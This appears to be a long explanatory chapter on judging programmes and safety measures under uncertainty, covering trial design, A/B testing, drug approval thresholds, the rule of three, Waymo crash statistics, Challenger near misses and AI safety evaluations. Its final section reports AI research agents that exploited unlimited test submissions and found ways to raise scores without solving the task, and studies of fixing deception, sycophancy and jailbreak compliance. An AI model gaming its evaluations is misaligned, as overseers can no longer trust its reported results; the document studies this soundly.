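More testing of the same kind may also leave the important question unanswered. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, discusses the Perry Preschool Project, a randomised trial in which 67% of the preschool group later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of the control group. Suppose a government wants to offer preschool without requiring it. If nobody knows which parents would accept, or whether preschool harms some children, the trial implies only that between 16% and 100% would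 graduate. At 16%, every child whose graduation depends on whether they attend preschool would get the wrong option. A larger trial of the same design would barely narrow this range, but a trial that randomised the offer would test the policy directly.

### Permanent harm and easy withdrawal

The result of this calculation changes greatly with the loss from a useless programme. The table keeps the gain at 10, the belief at 58% and the pass mark at eight, and leaves out delay.

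| Loss per school if the programme is useless | Adopt now | Test again, adopt on a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | −11.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | −78.2 | −0.7 |

The loss might be 40 if the district dismissed its specialist reading teachers to pay for the programme and couldn't hire them back. Adopting now would then be worse than doing nothing, so even a slow test would be better. With a loss of 200, the break-even belief is 95%, and a second pass raises belief only to about 94%, so the district should keep testing or drop the idea.

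The loss might be 1 if the programme is software that the district can cancel after a term. Adopting it now is better than running the second trial, which would reject a third of working programmes to avoid a small loss. Even the best pass mark for these stakes, five schools out of ten, raises the value of testing only to 5.5, and a delay that forfeited more than about 2% would remove testing's advantage over adopting now.

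But cheap withdrawal helps only if the district would notice that the programme was useless. The loan records of No Lean Season, for example, showed no sign of trouble. A district that plans to rely on withdrawal should therefore delay the programme in some schools for comparison, and decide beforehand what result would make it cancel.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

An organisation with many ideas also has to decide how to divide its participants among them. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, study this choice for A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that compare two versions of something, such as a web page. They argue that a few large tests are best if typical ideas supply most of the gains, but that it is better to test more ideas, even with fewer participants each, if most of the gains come from rare, very large successes.

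The argument uses a number α that describes how quickly large effects become rare. The probability that an idea's effect exceeds some large value x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, so a smaller α means more extreme effects, or fatter tails. Suppose a firm adopts only ideas whose estimates are at least five standard errors above zero. It will catch nearly every idea whose true effect is above seven standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants n, adding up the value of the ideas it catches gives

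value of a small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

Replacing one test with two half-sized tests of different ideas gains value if α is below 3 and loses value if α is above 3. At α = 3, halving a test's size halves its value. If α is 1.15, a half-sized test keeps 95% of the value, so two of them are worth almost twice as much as one full-sized test. If α is 4, a half-sized test keeps only 35%, so two of them are worth less than one full-sized test.

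*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft of the paper, estimated α from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The average experiment had about 20 million users. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. The draft calculated that running 20% more experiments, with fewer users in each, would increase expected profits by about 18%. The published abstract says only that simple changes could increase productivity.

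According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook on online experiments, Bing delayed a change to how it displayed ads for months, though the change took one engineer only a few days and was worth over $100 million a year. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change has such a large effect only once every few years.

The case for small tests is weaker for the two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important. For these, α was close to 4, so large tests may be better. Technical faults can produce a few huge false effects that look like fat tails, although the researchers removed experiments with signs of trouble. They also warn against applying the Bing results to settings such as anti-poverty programmes.

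Their model also assumes that tests cost nothing, that the firm can adopt every good idea, and that it gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) objects that the framework ignores false discoveries and the cost of implementing ideas. Implementation costs can reverse the advice, even without fat tails.

Suppose the ministry's reading programmes have normally distributed effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The ministry can run one trial with a standard error of 3 points, or divide the pupils among four trials of different programmes, each with a standard error of 6. It then adopts any programme whose shrunken estimate exceeds the cost of adopting it.

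| Cost of adopting a programme | Expected gain from one large trial | Expected gain from four small trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 points | 2.1 points |
| Equivalent to 3 points | 0.075 points | 0.024 points |

When adoption is free, any positive estimate is worth acting on, so four chances to find a good programme are better than one. When adoption costs 3 points, shrinkage makes the small trials much less useful. A programme has to show a gain of 15 points in a small trial before the ministry should adopt it, compared with 6 points in the large one, and only about 1% of small trials would produce such a result. (The figures come from a formula in Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*.)

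*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of model to Netflix, using an estimated bell curve of effects. If testing and adoption cost nothing, Netflix should run several orders of magnitude more tests, with fewer users in each, and adopt changes with p-values closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In some of the paper's simulations, insisting on p < 0.05 lost nearly 80% of the possible gains.

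They then asked what would justify the usual threshold of 0.05. For one Netflix programme, it would be right if adopting a change took several engineers roughly a year, or if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. They consider the first condition realistic for some ideas. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) also found the 0.05 rule far from optimal for decisions in Amazon's supply chain. These results apply best to companies that can reverse a bad change the same day, which a school district can seldom do.

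### Error rates and the severity of a disease

The usual standard for drug approval allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the US drug regulator should vary this figure with the severity of the disease. They put the best figure at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and at 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

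The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo measures harm per patient on a scale where 1 is equivalent to death. The harm from approving a useless drug is 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. The harm from rejecting a drug that works is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, based on deaths and disability from each disease. By the same formula as for the reading programme, the break-even belief is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71) = 9% for pancreatic cancer and about 58% for prostate cancer.

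The model also accounts for delay. Each extra patient per trial arm reduces the value of a working drug by 0.004%, because everyone waits slightly longer for it. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients per arm, so the wait reduces the drug's value by about 4%. The best trial for a prostate cancer drug has 2,414 patients per arm.

The principle is sound, but the exact thresholds depend on generous assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If only 10% did, the best threshold for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would be about 8.5%. They also set the harm of rejecting a working drug equal to the entire burden of the disease, as though the drug would eliminate it. For a drug that removed a tenth of the burden, approval would break even at about a 50% chance that the drug works, instead of 9%. A terminal disease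 probably justifies a threshold above 2.5%, but 28% is hard to defend for a drug that adds a few weeks of life.

### Dividing people between treatments

The calculations so far give all-or-nothing answers. Manski argues that when nobody knows which treatment is better, a planner can reasonably give each to part of the population. In his example, everyone in a community has caught a fatal disease called x-pox. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while giving one treatment to half the people and the other to the rest is certain to save half.

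Manski thinks either choice is defensible if everyone needs treatment at once. The case for dividing people is stronger if they fall ill in two waves. If 1,000 people fall ill first and 9,000 later, dividing the first wave between the treatments leads to 500 deaths, but doctors then know which treatment works and can save all 9,000.

One way to choose the fractions is the minimax-regret rule, which minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is how much worse the result is than it would have been with perfect knowledge. If the district gives the reading programme to a fraction d of its schools, its regret per school is 10 × (1 − d) if the programme works and 8 × d if it doesn't. The largest possible regret is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at d = 10/18, or about 56% of schools.

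This rule doesn't use the 58% belief. A district that trusted that figure and expected to learn nothing more would do better on average by giving the programme to every school. Manski's rule is for planners who don't have a credible probability, which is common when the base rate is a guess.

Dividing people at random also produces evidence, because each group serves as a control for the other. Under adaptive diversification, the planner uses the results from one cohort to set the fractions for the next. Manski suggests approving drugs this way, with limited sales while long trials continue and wider sales as the evidence improves. At present, permitted use jumps on the day of approval, as he points out in his slides *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*.

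Regulators have to decide how widely a drug can be sold before they know whether it is beneficial or harmful. This weakens one objection from the blog Healthcare Economist, that it is hard to justify limiting the sale of a beneficial drug and there is no reason to sell one that may be harmful. The blog's other objection, that longer trials would make drug development more expensive, is harder to answer.

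Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, acknowledges that large fixed costs can make it wasteful to run two systems side by side, and that some people think it is wrong in principle to treat similar people differently. Adaptive diversification also needs a series of groups, with each group's results arriving in time to help the next, so it would work poorly for a preschool programme whose benefits appear in adulthood.

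### Is it wrong to withhold a promising treatment?

Patients in a control group go without a treatment that may help them. When the disease is serious and the early results are good, withholding the treatment can seem cruel, and these patients may get nothing in return.

The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the treatment helps. Uncertainty about which group in a trial will do better is called equipoise. In the heart drug trial described earlier, doctors who thought they were withholding a benefit from the placebo group were in fact protecting those patients from harm.

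However, one group can have better prospects than the other even when the outcome is uncertain. At 58% belief, a school in the control group gives up an expected gain of $2,400, though it may turn out to be better off. The main justification for asking it to wait is the benefit to other schools, and relying on that justification requires more care. Adult patients can agree to take part in a trial, but pupils seldom choose their school's reading programme. Montazerhodjat and Lo add that standard trial designs don't count the harm to patients who get the inferior treatment during the trial. They think more patients should be assigned to a treatment for a life-threatening disease when earlier evidence favours it.

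A stronger reply applies when supply is scarce. If the district has trained teachers for only ten schools this year, the other schools will go without whether or not anyone runs a trial. Choosing the ten by lot deprives no additional school of the programme and gives every school the same chance, much as the lotteries for pre-kindergarten places did for children in Tennessee.

This reply no longer works once the district can supply every school, but by then the waiting schools may have provided the evidence the district needs. After a second pass, with belief at about 94%, each school still waiting gives up an expected gain of about $9,000 a year if the original figures are annual. Another trial would need a large expected benefit to justify that loss.

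## How can a safety measure be judged when success means that nothing happened?

A reading programme produces scores that a district can compare. A successful safety measure prevents an accident, and most of the time there would have been no accident anyway. Suppose a factory has one serious accident every ten years on average and fits new guards to its machines. The probability of a clean year is 90% if the guards do nothing and 95% if they halve the risk, so a clean year gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. Ten clean years would raise it to 1.65. (If the factory fitted the guards just after an accident, as road authorities treat sites after bad years, things would probably have looked better afterwards in any case.)

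A regulator with a thousand such factories could learn much more by fitting guards in 500 chosen at random. In one year it would expect about 50 accidents in the unguarded factories and 25 in the guarded ones. But many hazards are too rare or threaten too few sites for such a trial, so the people in charge have little evidence except a clean record.

### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, gave doctors a quick way to work out what a clean record rules out. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

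(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lower rates are also compatible with this record. A rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean trials 22% of the time, and a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can rule out only death rates above about 6%. If 2% of patients usually die, an average surgeon has a 36% chance of having no deaths in 50 operations.

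Using the bound as if it were an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the established operation kills 3% of patients and a new one has killed none of 50. A hospital that took the 6% bound as the new operation's death rate would reject it, although nothing in the record suggests that it is worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who choose such bounds to be conservative would do better to be candid and start from what they already know about similar cases. That knowledge supplies the base rate, which matters most when there are no failures to count.

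*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds makes the risk estimate even more pessimistic. If a procedure has two steps, each with 300 clean trials, adding the bounds gives a 2% risk that one of them fails. But if both steps really failed 1% of the time, two records that clean would occur only 0.25% of the time, compared with about 5% for one.

The rule can also be far too optimistic, because it assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use. CrowdStrike's four successful releases did not meet this assumption. Repeated trials of an AI agent have the same problem when they all test one situation.

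### When does a clean record become strong evidence?

The likelihood ratio shows how well a clean record separates two particular failure rates. If the more dangerous system fails at rate p₁ and the safer one at rate p₂, and both rates are small, then

likelihood ratio in favour of the safer system ≈ e^(n(p₁ − p₂))

If failures are independent, a clean record is e^x times as likely under the safer system as under the more dangerous one, where x is the number of extra failures the dangerous system should have had by now. A ratio of 10 requires about 2.3 extra expected failures, and a ratio of 20 requires about three. A clean record is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the dangerous system would probably have failed several times already.

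In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through an example with 520 trials, the size of a common safety test for AI models. The same arithmetic applies to valves or surgeons. If the true failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a record of no failures in 520 trials is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

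| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio for the safer rate after 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 | 3.7 | 918 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 | About 46,000 |

A single failure can also be evidence for either the higher or the lower of two possible failure rates. If the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure in 520 trials favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. If they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five failures.

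### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that comes from applying the rule of three to the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

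A fleet that kills people 20% less often than human drivers will still have some deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

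The safer driverless cars are, the fewer miles it takes to show that they are safer. If they cut deaths by 80%, demonstrating the improvement would take about 580 million miles, according to an exact calculation with the Poisson distribution. Even that was too far to drive in testing before release. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and recommended other kinds of test, pilot studies, and rules designed to change as evidence arrived.

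The miles have since come from carrying paying customers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By its count, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than would be expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

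| Type of crash causing any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
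| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are statistically significant. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference is not significant. The comparison covers only surface streets, not motorways.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when more crashes were expected. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, and the probability of avoiding them all by luck is about 1 in 20,000. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and the probability of a clean record by luck is 15%.

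For deaths alone, the evidence is still too thin. Waymo said in its spring edition that it had too few miles for a separate test, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that this is still so. At the 2013 rate, average drivers would have killed about three people over the distance, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles needed. The record isn't perfect. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the human figures include crashes regardless of fault too. With one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. (The national rate is a rough benchmark,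 since it includes motorways and country roads.)

Waymo produced these figures itself, from crash reports that it must file with the federal government and mileage that it chooses to publish. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute for vehicle insurers. It used the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The check isn't fully independent,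 because the mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's human benchmark includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The adjustment is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or driving an old car, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but automatic braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, where Waymo's advantage is smallest. An insurance-claims study that Waymo took part in also compared its cars with recent human-driven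 models and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars.

A harder problem is that the software keeps changing. The 271 million miles come from many versions, so the early miles are only indirect evidence about the current one. An update could introduce a new fault, as CrowdStrike's did, without changing the average for months.

### How near misses come to look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but, by luck, did not. Organisations often remember the good outcome rather than the warning.

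The first 24 space shuttle flights all returned safely, but on several of them hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. NASA kept flying the shuttles. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a seal failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the next.

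Suppose sound seals show damage on 1% of flights and flawed ones on 30%. Finding damage after a flight multiplies the odds of a flaw by 30. If sound seals always get the crew home and flawed ones do so 98% of the time, a safe landing multiplies those odds by only 0.98. Recording the flight simply as a success ignores the damage, which is much stronger evidence than the landing.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The 24 safe flights did little to show which was right, because such a run was only 1.27 times as probable at the managers' rate as at the engineers' rate. A loss within 25 flights was about 900 times as probable at the engineers' rate. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of 1 in 68.

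Comparing flights with and without ring damage might have helped, and the data were available before the launch. Engineers worried that cold made the rings stiff, but the discussion the night before concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only 0.3% of the time. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the flights were divided into warm and cold after the fact. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden the cause of the damage, much as leaving out failures makes risky business practices look good.

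Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge such events. Participants read about a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In a second, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived by luck. In a third, the same flaw destroyed it. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the failure, although the decisions were identical. Baron and Hershey had found the same outcome bias, but here the people who read the lucky version also knew about the flaw.

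In another experiment, participants controlled a vehicle on Mars as a dust storm approached. They all received the same estimate of the probability that driving through the storm would wreck the vehicle. Those who also learnt that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Some shift is reasonable, because survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower than stated. But the more experience the estimate is based on, the less a few safe drives should change it. The stakes were imaginary, so the experiments are better evidence of a tendency in judgement than of how often it causes accidents.

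The opposite mistake is to treat every near miss as a warning. After an explosion, investigators nearly always find earlier incidents at the tank that blew up. They need to know whether the tanks that didn't blow up had just as many.

### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes observers underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. However common they are, people can't find one in their own past that would have prevented them from existing.

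Suppose a catastrophe had probability P of happening during some period, and life would have survived it with probability Q. Among the possible histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is only 9%. As Q approaches zero, so does the share, whatever the value of P. An observer who estimated P from the historical frequency would be badly wrong, and the error would be largest for the deadliest events. The argument applies to hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

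Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could discover an always-fatal catastrophe in their own past but denies that this biases the estimate of its risk. The dispute is about whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose such a catastrophe has either a 1% or a 50% chance of striking in each million years, and ten million years have passed without one. If we assume that someone is here to look, a clean record is certain at both rates and the likelihood ratio is 1. But life might not have survived. Its chance of surviving was about 90% at the lower rate and 0.1% at the higher one, which gives a likelihood ratio of over 900 in favour of the lower rate.

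An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every shot misses. She could not have observed being killed, but she still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Nobody picked her out of a larger group, so this isn't survivorship bias.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that, with enough planets, some observers would find no catastrophes in their planet's past even if catastrophes were common. Whether this matters depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. The firing squad example makes Thomas's view more natural when the question is whether a particular planet was lucky.

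A short record of survival isn't reassuring, even when survival counts as evidence. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. By the rule of three, those 77 years exclude only annual risks above about 4%, even if we treat each year as an independent trial.

### Substitutes for waiting

Precursor events are the earlier steps in a chain that can end in an accident, such as a failed pump in a nuclear plant. They are useful because they happen more often:

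accident rate = precursor rate × share of precursors that become accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors since 1979 by calculating how likely each incident was to lead to reactor core damage. Suppose a new safeguard cuts a plant's precursors from 40 a year to 20, and 1 in 1,000 precursors becomes an accident. Luck is a poor explanation for a fall that large. It would take 150 years without an accident to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the same improvement.

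Precursors, the events that sometimes lead to accidents, are a reliable measure of a safeguard only if it doesn't change the share of them that become accidents. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a precursor of sudden death, but increased deaths. Waymo's cars have reduced crashes at junctions far more than rear-end crashes, so the usual ratio of deaths to crashes may not apply to them. Recorded precursors may also fall only because staff have stopped reporting them.

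Stress tests make failure more likely than in ordinary use. If high pressure makes a valve fail 100 times as often, 300 trials at high pressure without a failure rule out ordinary failure rates above 0.01%. The same number of trials at ordinary pressure would only rule out rates above 1%. The factor of 100 needs support, such as well-understood physics or results from earlier valves tested at both pressures, and the stress has to cause the same kind of failure that occurs in ordinary use. Testing O-rings at higher pressure on a warm day might have missed the effect of cold.

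A stress test also has to separate dangerous systems from safe ones, and even a very harsh test may do this poorly. In Kaur's example, 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones fail the test, so a single pass gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety. Reaching the same ratio with ordinary trials would take about 4,400 in a row without a failure, if dangerous systems failed 1 trial in 1,000 and safe ones 1 in 2,000. If 85% of safe systems also failed the stress test, a pass would give a ratio of only 1.5.

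Simulations can recreate accidents too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. How well these results apply to real roads depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what other road users would do. The reconstructions also can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because human drivers caused all the original crashes.

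Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose to see whether the safeguard catches it. Airport inspectors hide fake weapons in luggage, and Netflix has used a program that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours. Suppose a plant's alarm catches all of 60 planted faults. By the rule of three, it misses at most 5% of such faults. If real faults occur twice a year, at most about one should get past the alarm every ten years. Supporting the same claim from accident records would take 30 years without an accident.

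The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the operators must not know when to expect them. Testing the alarm with sixty copies of one fault gives little evidence about how well it catches other kinds. The plant also needs a separate estimate of how often real faults occur, which it can get from its records if the alarm logs the faults it catches. That log will not include faults that the alarm misses and that cause no accident, so inspectors have to look for those another way.

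## Do AI safety methods that pass small tests hold up in larger ones?

A safety method for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is anything meant to make a bad behaviour rarer. Developers can train the model on examples of better behaviour, filter dangerous requests before the model answers them, or have a second program monitor what it does. They usually judge these methods with a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Suppose a model gives in to 40 of 100 attempts to talk it into something harmful, and to 20 of them after extra training. Its score rises from 60% to 80%. Researchers often report this as the share of the safety gap closed:

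share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Here the training closed 20/40, or half, of the gap.

Luck can raise a benchmark score in several ways. The prompts are only a sample of what users might write. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Training is also random. A number called the seed determines the order of the examples and other arbitrary choices, so the same method with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

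The scoring may also be biased. Another AI model often grades the replies, and such judges tend to favour long or confident ones, so a method that only made replies longer could look like a safety improvement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives, even when the judge and human graders agree closely. Researchers can correct for this by having people grade a small random sample as well. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 replies. If it passes 82% of the sample and people pass only 74%, its pass rate is 8 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

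### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI agents had raised a safety-research score from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

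score = (student taught by weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, a student trained on correct answers gets 80%, and a student trained by the weak model gets 75%, the score is 15/20 = 0.75.

The students had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing methods, training models and sharing their findings. They worked for about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, and their best method reached 0.97.

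The agents never received the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test a validation set, used to choose between methods, and no longer a held-out test that played no part in developing them. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also found ways to raise scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Capping the number of submissions prevented this only at very low limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

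The 0.97 is therefore probably too high as a forecast, though luck is unlikely to explain most of a rise that large. New tasks provide better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice what the human-tuned methods had achieved. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made matters worse on code. It relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. Like the reading programme that worked only in schools with a librarian, the method had a real effect that depended on a local condition. (The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks but could not change the method itself.)

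They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. If they are right, the study contains no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The method may still work at production scale, since this is a single null result. The method needed the untrained model to have clear preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring them and suspect that a better one might have helped. But a company that had adopted the method because of its score on small models would have gained almost nothing.

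### Separate tests for search, choice and judgement

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), was more careful about the purpose of each test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

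The agents' score for each failure was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which made it hard to score well by exploiting a single test. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero.

| Purpose | Test | Who used the results |
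|---|---|---|
| Search | Three to five public benchmarks | The agents, after every attempt |
| Choice | A hidden benchmark with different scenarios or tasks | The researchers, to choose among the leading methods |
| Final judgement | Petri, an automated audit | Nobody used them to choose a method |

For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The test was fair because the researchers chose each method by its rank, without looking at its hidden score. If every comparison had been a coin toss, the probability of ten wins would have been 1 in 1,024.

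Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for the later tests, which made it a validation set and left Petri as the untouched test. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. But Claude models served as researcher, auditor and judge, so a shared blind spot could have affected all three roles.

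The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is direct evidence that some fixes still work in larger models. However, the original models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive.

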